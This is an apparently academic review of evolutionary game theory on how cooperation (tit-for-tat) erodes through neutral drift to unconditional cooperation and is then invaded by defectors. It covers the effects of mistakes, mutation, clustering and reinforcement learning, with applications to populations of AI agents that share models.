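A population of TFT almost always gives way to ALLC. Once ALLC has taken over, the next successful mutant is about 14 times as likely to be ALLD as TFT, because ALLD has a large advantage while TFT can spread only by drift. ALLD then gives way to TFT. If one offspring in 1,000 is a mutant, and it is equally likely to be either of the other two strategies, TFT lasts 2,000 generations on average, ALLC 136 and ALLD 1,600.

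*Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2005) reports the same cycle from ALLD to TFT to ALLC and back. In its model, TFT's complexity slightly lowers its payoff, so selection favours ALLC over TFT and adds to the effect of drift. ALLD is then the only strict Nash equilibrium, meaning the only strategy from which any change by a single agent lowers that agent's payoff. Imhof and colleagues showed that the population can still spend almost all of its time at TFT, although standard theory would predict that it ends up at ALLD.

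The same calculation without a complexity cost suggests how this can happen. It gives the following shares of time, rounded to whole percentages:

| Agents | Continuation probability δ | TFT | ALLC | ALLD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.75 | 55% | 4% | 41% |
| 100 | 0.75 | 33% | 1% | 66% |
| 20 | 0.99 | 77% | 5% | 18% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 89% | 1% | 9% |

Drift replaces TFT with ALLC equally often in all four cases. The cases differ in how quickly TFT returns after defectors have taken over. At δ = 0.75, TFT earns less than ALLD until it has about 18 copies among 100 agents, and it can reach that number only by chance. At δ = 0.99, two copies are enough. Longer interactions therefore favour cooperation here mainly by shortening the periods of defection, and do little to stop the drift that leads to them.

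The takeover by defectors can be slow. Altrock and colleagues found that defection spreads fast at first in a small group of cooperators, but the final steps can take a long time, so an advantageous variant sometimes needs longer to take over than a neutral one would.

### Stability in finite populations

The standard definition of an evolutionarily stable strategy ignores the possibility that a mutant does worse than the residents at first but still takes over by chance. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004), in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, therefore proposed that a strategy is stable if a single mutant has lower fitness than the residents and its chance of taking over is below 1/N, the chance for a neutral variant in a population of size N.

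TFT fails this test at every population size because ALLC earns the same payoff and takes over with probability exactly 1/N. The result for ALLD depends on population size and the strength of selection. A single TFT agent always does worse than the defectors around it, so ALLD meets the first condition. At β = 1, ALLD fails the second condition with 20 agents, where TFT takes over with probability 6.2%, above the neutral 5%. It meets that condition with 100 agents, where the probability is 0.5%, below the neutral 1%.

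In the reference game, if selection is very weak, TFT has a better than neutral chance of replacing ALLD in any population of more than six agents. This follows from a result by Nowak and colleagues. In large populations under weak selection, TFT's chance is better than neutral if the share it needs to do as well as ALLD is below one third. In the reference game that share is one sixth.

Nowak and colleagues also found that intermediate population sizes are best for starting cooperation. In very small populations, an agent that helps a partner is helping one of its few competitors. In very large ones, selection removes TFT before drift can make it common enough for selection to favor it. *Stochasticity and evolutionary stability* therefore uses the product of population size and selection intensity to determine which concept of stability applies. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies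 of direct reciprocity* gives an example with 100 agents in which TFT replaces ALLD with probability 1.3%, slightly above the neutral 1%. The 1.3% is more than twice the probability at β = 1 in the reference game, so we cannot tell from population size alone whether defection is stable.

Stewart and Plotkin (2014), in *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, use a weaker criterion called evolutionary robustness. A strategy is robust if selection favours no mutant against it, even if some variants are neutral. When selection is strong, this is the same as being a Nash equilibrium. When selection is weak, it means no mutant takes over with probability above 1/N, where N is the population size.

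Their model covers very long games and strategies that remember one round. A strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating: p_cc, p_cd, p_dc and p_dd. The first letter is the agent's own last move and the second is its partner's. Strategies that always cooperate with copies of themselves have p_cc = 1. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, they are robust if

p_dc < 3(1 − p_cd) and p_dd < 2(1 − p_cd)

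TFT satisfies both inequalities and ALLC satisfies neither. A forgiving version of TFT, which cooperates with probability q after its partner defects, is robust as long as q is below 2/3. The invasion threshold in very long games has the same ceiling, because a defector does equally well whether two thirds of its partners always forgive it or all of them forgive it two thirds of the time.

Robust strategies can still be invaded indirectly. ALLC is neutral against every robust strategy that cooperates with itself, so drift can carry the population out of the robust set. The size of that set therefore matters. The inequalities hold for 71% of strategies with p_cc = 1, while the corresponding conditions hold for only 13% of strategies that defect against themselves. With a benefit-to-cost ratio of 1.5, the figures are 21% and 30%. Stewart and Plotkin found that these proportions predict fairly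 well how much time a population spends cooperating or defecting.

They then let payoffs mutate along with strategies, starting with 100 agents, a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1. Mutations that raised the benefit also raised the cost. At first, selection favoured these mutations because they raised the payoff for mutual cooperation. But the ratio of benefit to cost fell, fewer cooperative strategies remained robust, and defection took over even though that payoff was still rising. When mutations raised the benefit without raising the cost, cooperation remained stable.

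### Which strategies the model includes

With only TFT and ALLD in the model, 20 agents in the reference game at β = 1 would spend 99.97% of their time at TFT. Adding ALLC reduces the time spent cooperating to 59%. Although ALLC never defects and the population spends only 4% of its time there, it allows the population to move from TFT to ALLD. A strategy's rarity is therefore not enough reason to leave it out of a model.

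García and Traulsen simulated the three strategies with 20 agents, a selection intensity of 1 and a mutation rate of 0.001. The population spent much of its time in mixtures of TFT and ALLC, until drift produced enough ALLC agents for defectors to invade. They also ran simulations with all eight deterministic strategies that respond to a partner's last move. Cooperation was less common in those runs, and a strategy that cooperates once and then always defects could become about as common as ALLD.

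Part of the drop in cooperation comes simply from which strategies are included. If payoffs had no effect, a population would spend equal time at each strategy. It would then cooperate two thirds of the time with TFT, ALLC and ALLD, but only half of the time with all eight strategies. This bias matters most when selection is weak. García and Traulsen found that under very strong selection, TFT and ALLD were the most common strategies in the larger set too.

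The effect is larger in models of indirect reciprocity, in which agents decide whether to help a partner based on its reputation. Such models usually give every agent the same norm for judging others. García and Traulsen discuss a model that lets agents differ in their norms as well as in how they act on reputations, which increases the number of strategies from 4 to 64. Agents that act on reputations in the same way can hold different norms and still earn the same payoff, so the norms drift and cooperation collapses.

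A fuller set of strategies can also increase cooperation. In *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation*, Song, Ogbo and colleagues (2026) studied a one-shot game in which each player can first signal an intention to cooperate or stay silent. Sending the signal carries no penalty and doesn't commit the player to cooperating. A strategy specifies whether to signal, what to do if the partner signals, and what to do if the partner stays silent, so there are eight possible strategies. An earlier model by some of the same researchers included four of them.

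This game contains the same kind of hidden variant as the reference game. One strategy signals and cooperates only with partners that signal, while another signals and cooperates with everyone. Together they always cooperate, so their different responses to silence never show, but a silent defector can exploit only the second. In Song and colleagues' model, agents lose some payoff if their move depends on the partner's signal, which gives the unconditional cooperator an advantage.

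When anyone could meet anyone, defection dominated with either set of strategies. But when agents on a grid of 40,000 played only with their four neighbours, high cooperation persisted up to a dilemma strength of about 0.3 with the full set, compared with about 0.15 with the smaller set. Dilemma strength is the cost of cooperating divided by the net gain from mutual cooperation, and is 0.5 in the reference game. The difference came largely from an odd strategy that the earlier model had omitted. It stays silent, defects against partners that signal, and cooperates with silent ones. It invades unconditional cooperators, but silent defectors invade it in turn, and conditional cooperators then replace the defectors.

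These results show that a restricted set of strategies can bias a model in either direction, though they don't contradict those of García and Traulsen, since the games and population structures differ. The crossing rate of 1.8μ is therefore best read as the rate for one route. Other neutral variants would add more routes.

### Many copies of one model

The drift calculation assumes that agents change one at a time and independently, which is doubtful for AI agents. The following is inferred from the model, not from evidence about deployed systems.

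Suppose that 10,000 agents are split into ten groups of 1,000, and that every agent in a group has the same model and prompt. If groups change and replace one another as units, the population drifts as if it had ten members. ALLC then passes the threshold when six groups play it. A single group that switches to ALLC has a 1 in 6 chance of spreading it that far, compared with 1 in 5,556 for a single agent among 10,000 independent ones. When ALLC does reach the threshold, it takes about three generations with groups, compared with 3,500 with independent agents.

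Changing agents in batches does not necessarily make crossings more frequent. Suppose that Nμ agents turn into ALLC agents per generation on average, but always m at a time. There are then Nμ/m batches per generation, and each reaches the threshold with probability m/(x*N), so the crossing rate is again μ/x*. Larger batches are more likely to reach the threshold but are rarer in exact proportion, as long as no batch is large enough to cross it at once. However, a large batch leaves an operator far fewer generations in which to notice the change. If a batch converts 30 of 100 agents, ALLC has a 54% chance of reaching 56 copies.

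A single model update can also take the population past the danger point without drift. If 60% of the agents in a TFT population run on one model and an update removes its tendency to retaliate, ALLC goes from zero to 60% in one step and defection becomes profitable. The risk in this case depends on how often developers release updates that change how a model responds to defection, which μ/x* does not measure.

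Drift is equally likely to add or remove an ALLC agent, but a developer who updates a model to be more accommodating may push many agents towards ALLC, and competing developers may do the same for similar reasons. García and Traulsen warn that cooperation can break down when new strategies fall outside the set that a designer considered, and they doubt that the algorithms of commercial agents will become fully transparent. Without that transparency, an outside observer would have trouble estimating how often such changes occur.

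Shared models also make repairs faster. Once ALLC has replaced TFT throughout a population of independent agents, TFT can return only by drift, and a defector will probably appear before it does. If the agents share a model, an operator who notices that an update has removed retaliation can restore it in every copy at once.

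## How mistakes, mutation and clustering expose hidden variants to selection

ALLC is a neutral variant of TFT only as long as nobody defects. Defections occur in most real populations, because agents make mistakes and mutation keeps producing new defectors. Selection may therefore act on ALLC long before drift carries it to the invasion threshold of 5/9, but selection does not always favour TFT.

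### A small share of defectors

Suppose ALLD stays at 2% of the population. TFT averages 0.75 per round against ALLD, while ALLC averages 0. Both earn 3 per round against everyone else, so TFT earns 0.02 × 0.75 = 0.015 more per round than ALLC.

In a Moran process with fitness equal to exp(payoff), the number of ALLC agents is then about 1.015 times as likely to fall as to rise. If s is the payoff difference, a single ALLC agent's chance of reaching k copies before its line dies out is

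(eˢ − 1)/(eˢᵏ − 1)

This approaches the neutral value of 1/k as s approaches zero. With s = 0.015, it gives the following chances of reaching the threshold.

| Agents | Copies needed | Chance without defectors | Chance with 2% ALLD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 56 | 1.8% | about 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 556 | 0.18% | about 0.0004% |

Among 100 agents, luck still outweighs such a small difference. Among 1,000, ALLC has to grow despite its disadvantage for ten times as long, and its chance of succeeding falls by a factor of about 500. The rate of crossings therefore depends heavily on population size, which has no effect on it under pure drift. At a mutation rate of one in 10,000 towards ALLC, the average wait for the first crossing rises from 5,600 to about 8,700 generations with 100 agents, and from 5,700 to between two and three million with 1,000.

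The fixed share of ALLD is an approximation, so the figures are only a guide to the size of the effect. Two defectors among 100 agents will often die out for a while, and ALLC then drifts freely. Defectors do better as ALLC spreads, so their share rises, which strengthens selection against ALLC but brings the population closer to a full invasion.

This protection lowers what TFT agents earn from 3 to 2.955 per round, because they sometimes meet a defector. Selection also removes defectors, so new ones must keep entering the population. If everyone else plays TFT, about 1.4% of new agents must be defectors to hold ALLD at 2%.

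### Mistakes can favour either strategy

An agent may also defect by mistake, for instance because a tool call fails. If this happens between two TFT players, the partner retaliates, the first player retaliates in turn, and the two alternate defections until the match ends or another mistake interrupts them. An ALLC player ends this cycle by continuing to cooperate. Mistakes among cooperators thus favour ALLC over TFT.

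Other conditional cooperators handle mistakes better than TFT. Contrite TFT retaliates like TFT, but after defecting by mistake it accepts one retaliation without defecting in response. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after earning 3 or 4 and switches after earning 0 or 1. When one of two win-stay, lose-shift players defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation.

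The next table shows how a rare ALLC agent does among each of these residents in the reference game when 1% of intended cooperative moves fail. The calculation treats mistakes one at a time, which is accurate enough when they are rare.

| Resident | ALLC's payoff per round relative to the resident's |
| --- | --- |
| TFT | +0.0375 |
| Contrite TFT | −0.0075 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | −0.15 |

ALLC no longer depends on chance to spread among TFT players. Without defectors, selection raises its share to five sixths of the population, well above the invasion threshold. Contrite TFT does slightly better than ALLC because it saves the cost of cooperating when it retaliates, and the offender doesn't strike back. If 2% of moves fail, its advantage is 0.015, the same as TFT's advantage in the example with 2% ALLD. Win-stay, lose-shift has a much larger advantage because it exploits unconditional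 cooperators. Once a mistake has earned it a payoff of 4 against ALLC, it keeps defecting. It is also easier to exploit than TFT. ALLD earns 2.71 per round against it, which is still less than 3.

Robert Boyd (1989) gave the general condition in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*. If every move has some chance of going wrong, every history can occur, so every response is sometimes used. A strategy can then be evolutionarily stable if it is the strict best reply to itself after every history. Boyd found that a modified TFT meets this condition. In the reference game, an offender that accepts retaliation earns 0 in that round and 3 in the next, whereas one that defects again earns 1 and still has to make amends later. Accepting is better when 3δ > 1, which means the continuation probability δ must exceed 1/3.

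Boyd found that ALLD also meets the condition. A population can leave ALLD through the neutral variant suspicious tit-for-tat, but this variant cooperates after a partner cooperates by mistake, which lowers its payoff by 0.75 each time. Mistakes therefore make it harder for a population to leave defection as well as cooperation.

Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin reached a more optimistic conclusion in 1990. They assumed that mistakes are very rare, that strategies have finite complexity, and that players care as much about distant rounds as about the next one. Under these conditions, only cooperative strategies can be evolutionarily stable in the prisoner's dilemma, and win-stay, lose-shift is stable with payoffs like those of the reference game. ALLD is unstable because a variant can use a few unusual moves to recognise its own kind and then cooperate with it. Those moves don't lower the variant's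 average payoff in an endless match between perfectly patient players, but they do lower its payoff at δ = 0.75, which is why ALLD can remain stable in Boyd's setting.

*Trembles may support cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma game* presents a model in which mistakes make some conditionally cooperative strategies stable, but only if the benefits of cooperation are neither too low nor too high.

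Even where the stability conditions hold, selection acts only weakly on responses to rare histories. If 1% of moves fail, a response that requires two particular mistakes in a row comes into play about once in 10,000 opportunities, and the payoff difference it produces is so small that drift would still dominate in a population of 1,000. A response that requires ten mistakes has about a 10⁻²⁰ chance of coming into play. In practice, mistakes reveal that a strategy fails to retaliate, but they almost never reveal a response triggered by a long, specific sequence of moves.

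### When agents see different histories

Contrite TFT works only if both agents know who defected by mistake. They may disagree if each has only its own imperfect evidence, for example when an agent can't tell whether its partner refused a request or never received it. Economists call this private monitoring.

Players can cooperate under private monitoring through a belief-free equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply whatever its partner has observed, so neither player has to guess what the other saw.

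The reference game has an example even without misperception. Suppose residents play a forgiving TFT that cooperates after 5/9 of its partner's defections. By defecting, the partner gains 1 in the current round and loses an expected 0.75 × 3 × 4/9 = 1 in the next. The partner is therefore indifferent between cooperating and defecting after every history.

The equilibrium is fragile because ALLD averages 3 against these residents, the same as they earn from each other. A resident earns only 0.33 against ALLD, while ALLD earns 1 against itself, so defectors gain an advantage as soon as a few of them are present.

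Heller (2017), in *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria*, proved that essentially no belief-free equilibrium is evolutionarily stable, except those that repeat an equilibrium of the one-shot game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a strategy that defects whenever defection is among the best replies can displace the residents, and ALLD can then displace that strategy. Neither step requires drift, unlike an indirect invasion through a neutral variant.

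According to Heller, cooperation can still be stable if the players' observations are so strongly correlated that they nearly always see the same thing, or if the players can tell each other what they saw. A log of moves that both AI agents can read would presumably have a similar effect. Heller leaves open whether a new mechanism could stabilise cooperation without either of these.

### The best mutation rate

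Mutation can also supply the defectors that limit the spread of ALLC. Most models leave out this effect because they assume mutations are very rare. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak, 2023) drops that assumption and varies the mutation rate.

The simulations used populations of 100 and 200 agents that played very long donation games. The agents used reactive strategies, which respond only to the partner's last move and can cooperate with any probability. In each generation, an agent adopted a random strategy with probability u. Otherwise, it compared its payoff with that of another randomly chosen agent and was more likely to copy that agent's strategy if that agent had earned more.

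When mutations were extremely rare, the agents cooperated little if the cost of cooperation exceeded half the benefit. At a mutation rate of u = 0.01, cooperation was often high even above that cost. The best rates for 100 agents were between 0.01 and 0.03. At u = 1, all agents choose at random, so half of all moves are cooperative. As u falls, cooperation first drops towards zero because ALLD does best against agents that choose at random, then jumps to a high level at around u = 0.1 and declines again as u approaches 0.0001.

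To find the cause, Tkadlec and colleagues reduced the model to ALLD, ALLC and a generous version of TFT that forgives 10% of defections. With a cost of 70% of the benefit, about 90% of moves were cooperative at mutation rates between roughly 0.025 and 0.06, while almost everyone defected at rates below 0.004. When they replaced ALLC with a second copy of ALLD, cooperation was high at every sufficiently low mutation rate. This is good evidence that drift towards ALLC destroys cooperation when mutations are rare.

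Frequent mutation keeps a few defectors in the population, so generous TFT earns strictly more than ALLC. It also keeps introducing generous TFT into populations of defectors, where several copies must be present at once to do better than ALLD.

A similar balance exists in the reference game with fitness equal to exp(payoff). If 3% of new agents adopt TFT, ALLC or ALLD at random, a very large population that starts out cooperative settles at about 67% TFT, 30% ALLC and 2.5% ALLD. Mutation keeps adding ALLC agents, but the defectors hold ALLC's share well below 5/9.

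The defections can also come from strategies that are not inherited. Tkadlec and colleagues let agents play a random strategy in some of their interactions without passing it on. This also increased cooperation, but by less, sometimes much less. Exploratory moves by learning agents could have a similar effect.

### Larger populations and longer spells

Tkadlec and colleagues simulated at most 200 agents. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, extended the approach to up to 100,000. To save computing time, Nowak had each agent play only a few random partners per generation instead of the whole population. Strategies could respond to both players' moves in the last round or the last two rounds. Every move had at least a one in 10,000 chance of going against the strategy's usual response.

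With 1,000 agents and a mutation rate of 0.01, these populations reached the highest possible average payoff in every prisoner's dilemma that Nowak tried. In donation games, they sustained high cooperation even when the cost was 95% of the benefit. Populations of 10,000 sustained it when the cost was as high as 99.7% of the benefit, but cooperation collapsed at 99.8%.

Nowak also measured how long cooperation and defection lasted when the cost was 95% of the benefit. A cooperative spell began when the average payoff rose above 90% of the maximum and ended when it fell below 70%. With 100 agents, more mutation only shortened cooperative spells. With 1,000 agents, a mutation rate of about 0.0003 lengthened them to about 50,000 generations, roughly 2.5 times their length when mutations were very rare. Defecting spells in the larger population lasted about 80,000 generations at low mutation rates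 but only a few hundred at a rate of about 0.005.

The difference between 100 and 1,000 agents fits the calculation with 2% ALLD, in which the same disadvantage barely slowed ALLC in the smaller population and almost stopped it in the larger one. Nowak likewise reports that cooperation usually ended because reciprocators drifted towards being too lenient, and that a diverse population slowed this drift.

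These results are consistent with the theorem that every equilibrium can fall to an indirect invasion, because the theorem does not specify how often that happens. In the simulations, mutation made it harder for the population to drift out of cooperation and easier for it to leave defection. With 1,000 agents and stronger selection, the population cooperated more than 90% of the time at mutation rates between 0.0003 and 0.04. Cooperation still broke down from time to time, and Nowak writes that it is "never fully stable".

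### Mutation as an alarm response

Constant mutation wastes some payoff, because many mutants do badly. Pal, Lambert and Nowak (2025), in *Stabilizing unconditional cooperation*, considered a population that mutates only when defectors are present. Everyone plays ALLC until a defector appears. The defector triggers an alarm, after which some offspring of ALLC agents play a rescue strategy instead. The alarm stops when the last defector is gone.

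Pal and colleagues tested 16 possible rescuers, which were all the deterministic strategies that respond to the last round, using 100 agents, a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1. Tit-for-tat (TFT) was the best, at a high but not maximal mutation rate. If too many agents switched, TFT could take over and unconditional cooperation (ALLC) did not return. When the alarm came only after 25 agents had become defectors, TFT was the only rescuer that still restored ALLC almost every time.

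TFT's trouble with mistakes is an advantage here. Over a very long match with rare mistakes, two TFT players earn only half the payoff of full cooperation, so ALLC displaces them once the defectors have gone. Win-stay, lose-shift also suppresses defectors, but it exploits ALLC and tends to take over. Responding to defectors with a poorly chosen strategy, such as one that does the opposite of TFT, made an ALLD takeover more likely than it was with no response.

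For an infinitely large population, they derived an exact optimum. In this version ALLC turns into TFT at a constant rate, with or without an alarm. The rate that gives ALLC its largest stable share is

μ₁ = b(1 − √(1 + c²/(b − c)²)) + c²/(b − c)

With b = 3 and c = 1, the optimal rate at which ALLC agents switch strategy is about 0.146 per unit of time, and the population settles at 62% ALLC and 38% TFT, with no defectors. At lower rates some defectors persist, and at higher rates TFT displaces more of ALLC than necessary. The optimal rate is high, since about one in seven ALLC agents would switch in the time it takes a payoff advantage of 1 to multiply a rare strategy's share by 2.7.

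In the alarm version, Pal and colleagues assume that every ALLC agent's offspring respond to the alarm. But without defectors, an ALLC agent whose offspring respond earns exactly as much as one whose offspring ignore it, so the response can be lost through drift. An operator could avoid this problem by running the alarm centrally, where selection among the agents cannot affect it.

### Which mutants appear

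More mutation helps only if it produces the right mutants. If every mutation turned a TFT agent into ALLC, a higher mutation rate would bring the population to the threshold sooner.

García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, compared two mutation rules for the eight deterministic strategies that respond to a partner's last move. One rule let any strategy mutate into any other, while the second let a mutation change only one of the three entries that define a strategy. TFT, written as (1, 1, 0), is one change away from ALLC, (1, 1, 1), but two from ALLD, (0, 0, 0). Under the one-entry rule, TFT can therefore still lose its retaliation in a single mutation, but ALLD can no longer mutate directly into TFT.

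Tit-for-tat (TFT) was the most common strategy under unrestricted mutations, except when selection was very strong. Always defect (ALLD) overtook it at a much lower selection intensity when each mutation could change only one entry. García and Traulsen also showed that, for two competing strategies, sufficiently unequal mutation rates can reverse any payoff advantage unless selection is infinitely strong.

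Nowak's favourable results also depend on a particular mutation process. Two thirds of the entries in a new strategy were close to never or always cooperating, and the rest could take any value in between. When he drew every entry uniformly from the whole range, many games no longer reached the maximum payoff. Rewording one instruction in an AI agent's prompt could resemble changing one entry, while replacing the whole model is more like drawing a new strategy.

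Mutants can also make defection more profitable before they make it less so. *When and how does mutation-generated variation promote the evolution of cooperation?* (2019) examines this in games with a fixed number of rounds. Meeting random mutants usually benefits ALLD most, because some of them cooperate with it. In the simulations, cooperation still increased at intermediate mutation rates, but the agents responsible were exploiting others' willingness to cooperate, not triggering reciprocity. A higher rate of cooperation therefore doesn't prove that such a population can still retaliate.

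### Clustering

So far, partners have met at random. In many populations, agents meet others with the same strategy more often than they would by chance, for example because a company's agents deal mostly with each other. In a simple model of this clustering, with probability r an agent meets another with the same strategy, and otherwise it meets a random member of the population.

A rare ALLD agent can exploit only the partners it meets at random. The invasion threshold therefore rises to

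x* = [(b − c)/(b(1 − r)) − (1 − δ)]/δ

At r = 0 this equals the earlier formula. Clustering also helps TFT enter a population of defectors, because TFT agents sometimes meet each other even when they are rare. In the reference game, it has these effects:

| Clustering r | ALLC share at which defection pays | TFT share needed to do as well as ALLD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 55.6% | 16.7% |
| 0.05 | 60.2% | 9.6% |
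| 0.10 | 65.4% | 1.9% |
| 0.20 | 77.8% | none |
| 0.30 | 93.7% | none |
| 1/3 or more | never pays | none |

At r = 1/3, the cost-to-benefit ratio, even an all-ALLC population resists rare defectors. Losing the ability to retaliate is then harmless, because enough of the benefit from cooperating goes to other cooperators.

Below that level, clustering does little to slow drift. ALLC and TFT earn the same when there are no defectors, and at r = 0.1 the rate at which drift reaches the threshold falls only from 1.8μ to about 1.5μ. If a few defectors are present, clustering slightly weakens selection against ALLC, because both ALLC and TFT meet defectors less often. Clustering mainly shortens periods of defection. In a large population, a single TFT agent does better than the defectors around it once r exceeds 1/9. Longer matches require much less clustering, only about 0.5% at δ = 0.99.

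Van Veelen, García and colleagues (2012) studied this combination in *Direct reciprocity in structured populations*, with agents that could evolve any strategy a finite automaton can represent. When partners met at random, indirect invasions again produced cycles, and defection was considerably more common than cooperation. In repeated games with a small amount of clustering, highly cooperative strategies prevailed.

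For AI agents, r has to measure similarity in strategy, because agents that share a brand or model can still have different strategies. Two copies of one model may respond differently to a defection if their prompts differ, and an operator who groups agents by model would then get less clustering by strategy than expected.

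## How learning changes the predictions of evolutionary models

In the models described so far, an agent keeps its strategy until a copy of another agent replaces it. Many AI agents also change through reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn more reward. Machine-learning researchers call an agent's current strategy its policy.

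Copying favours agents that earn more than other agents, whereas learning favours a policy that earns more than the same agent's alternatives, even if its partners earn more still. A learner can also find a new strategy by itself, while copying only spreads strategies that some agent already plays. Both processes can affect deployed agents, since a developer may keep training a model while some of its users switch to a competitor's.

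### When learning follows the replicator equation

Suppose an agent picks a strategy at random at the start of each match, choosing strategy i with probability xᵢ. After the match it makes that strategy more likely, in proportion to the payoff r it has just earned, and every other strategy j less likely:

xᵢ → xᵢ + θr(1 − xᵢ)

xⱼ → xⱼ − θrxⱼ

The learning rate θ sets the size of each step. The economist John Cross proposed this rule in 1973. On average, it changes xᵢ by θxᵢ(fᵢ − f̄) per match, which is θ times the rate given by the replicator equation. If an agent and its partners each play TFT 90% of the time and ALLD 10% of the time, then at θ = 0.01 the agent's probability of playing ALLD falls by about 0.001 per match. That is θ times the rate of about 0.1 found earlier for a population with these shares.

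The rule also produces a counterpart to drift. If all partners cooperate, TFT and ALLC both earn 3, but each match still reinforces whichever one the agent played, so the agent eventually settles on one of them by chance. An agent that starts with a 10% chance of playing ALLC has a 10% chance of settling on it, just as a neutral variant with a 10% share of a finite population has a 10% chance of taking over.

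Bauer, West and colleagues (2026), in *Mutation-bias learning*, add a small pull towards a fixed mix of strategies, in which strategy i has share cᵢ. Their rule then follows the replicator–mutator equation:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄) + M(cᵢ − xᵢ)

The last term acts like mutation of strength M, although nothing reproduces. Bauer and colleagues proved that over any fixed period, the learner's random path stays arbitrarily close to the solution of this equation if the learning rate is small enough. The proof does not guarantee that the path stays close forever. But if the equation has an equilibrium that attracts every starting point, a learner with a small enough learning rate will keep returning close to that equilibrium.

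The equation can be solved for the reference game by treating the choice of TFT, ALLC or ALLD for a whole match as one action. With M = 0.03 and a pull towards equal shares, learners that start out cooperative settle at about 65% TFT, 33% ALLC and 2% ALLD. A small amount of random mutation produces a similar mix in a very large population of copied agents. So among these learners too, occasional defection keeps ALLC well below the invasion threshold of 5/9.

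Some plausible learning rules behave less predictably. Bauer and colleagues compared their rule with three others in versions of rock–paper–scissors. One of these was frequency-adjusted Q-learning, which earlier researchers had linked to a similar equation, but without the rigorous proof that Bauer and colleagues' rule has. With three actions, all four rules approached the equilibrium. With five, frequency-adjusted Q-learning no longer did so reliably, and with nine, only Bauer and colleagues' rule still worked. Better settings might help the others, but there is no theory for choosing them. In a three-player game, all four rules failed to reach the equilibrium and appeared to circle it. The equation explains this failure for Bauer and colleagues' rule, because the equilibrium is unstable under that equation.

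### Learning a response to each situation

The players in these experiments have no memory. An agent that learns a separate response to each situation poses a harder problem, because it learns only from situations that arise.

Barfuss and colleagues describe an idealised equation for learning agents. In each situation, it multiplies the probability of an action by a factor that grows with how much better that action did than expected. The equation averages out all chance events and updates every situation at once, including those that the current strategies never reach. A real agent has no experience of unreached situations, so its responses there can drift in ways the equation leaves out.

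Partners that learn cause a further problem, because the standard theory of reinforcement learning assumes an environment with fixed rules. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that this assumption holds for an agent playing with others only if the others have stopped learning. For instance, an agent may learn from TFT partners that defection isn't worthwhile. If those partners later stop retaliating, its experience becomes misleading, and it will find out only by defecting again.

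### Why reward does not maintain retaliation

A learner can adjust p, its probability of cooperating after its partner cooperates, and q, its probability of cooperating after its partner defects. Learners commonly follow the payoff gradient, which means they change p and q in the direction that raises their payoff fastest.

If everyone starts by cooperating and has p = 1, every agent earns 3 per round at any value of q. The gradient on q is therefore zero, and reward neither strengthens nor weakens retaliation.

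A general formula shows what would change this. Let r be the partner's own p minus its q, or how much more likely the partner is to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. One extra cooperative move costs the learner c. It also makes the partner more likely to cooperate in the next round, which is worth δbr. The gradient on q is

∂Π/∂q = δ(1 − X)(δbr − c)/(1 − δ²rr′)

where X is the share of rounds in which the partner cooperates, weighted like the payoffs, and r′ is the learner's own p minus q. The denominator accounts for later moves that echo the first. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, derive the corresponding formula for endless matches, and this version adds the continuation probability.

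The factor 1 − X is the share of rounds in which the partner defects, so the gradient is zero if the partner never defects. The gradient on p has X in place of 1 − X. Learning in a cooperative population therefore constantly trains the response to cooperation but not the response to defection.

With no gradient, q moves only through noise in training. A rare ALLD player earns more than the residents once the residents' average q exceeds 5/9, which is also the invasion threshold for ALLC. Suppose each update moves q up or down by 0.01 with equal probability, and q stays between 0 and 1. A learner that starts as TFT then takes about 3,100 updates on average to reach 5/9.

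A population of independent learners is safer than this suggests. In the long run, each learner's q is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so the population average stays close to one half, just below the danger point of 5/9. The average exceeds 5/9 about 27% of the time with 10 learners, about 3% with 100, and practically never with 1,000. Agents that copy each other lack this protection because copying makes them alike, so the whole population can drift together. Agents that share one set of trained weights lack it too. Their common q would exceed 5/9 about 44% of the time, however many agents there are.

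These figures are based on unbiased noise, but the noise in real training may be biased. For example, if the training data reward accommodating behaviour in general, q could rise steadily even if no partner ever defects.

### Exploration and the direction of the gradient

Learners usually explore, so some will occasionally defect even in a cooperative population. How agents respond to defection then affects their payoffs, much as it does when agents make mistakes in evolutionary models. But whether retaliation or forgiveness earns more reward depends on an agent's partners.

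The next table applies the formula to a learner that almost always forgives, when 1% of intended cooperative moves turn into defections. The learner gains by forgiving more where the number is positive and by retaliating more where it is negative.

| Partner | r | Gradient on q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TFT | 1 | +0.016 |
| Forgiving TFT with q = 5/9 | 4/9 | 0 |
| ALLC | 0 | −0.0075 |
| ALLD | 0 | −0.75 |

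Forgiving a TFT partner raises an agent's payoff because it prevents a series of mutual retaliations. Forgiving ALLC or ALLD lowers the payoff, since neither responds to forgiveness. The loss is about 100 times as large with ALLD, because ALLD defects in every round, while ALLC defects only when it explores.

A few persistent defectors therefore have a large influence. If about 2% of a TFT population plays ALLD, this learner no longer gains by forgiving more, and if the share is larger, it learns to retaliate. In a mixture of TFT and ALLC, by contrast, it learns to retaliate only if ALLC exceeds 69%. Defection already becomes profitable at 55.6% ALLC, so exploration by cooperators comes too late to protect the population.

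Such learning is also slow. With 1% exploration and an average match of four rounds, an agent whose partners otherwise always cooperate responds to an exploratory defection about once in 33 matches.

If all learners have the same p and q, exploration moves q towards exactly 5/9. Learners do better by forgiving more when q is below that value and by retaliating more when it is above. The resulting strategy is a generous version of tit-for-tat, at the limit of how forgiving a strategy can be and still keep defectors out.

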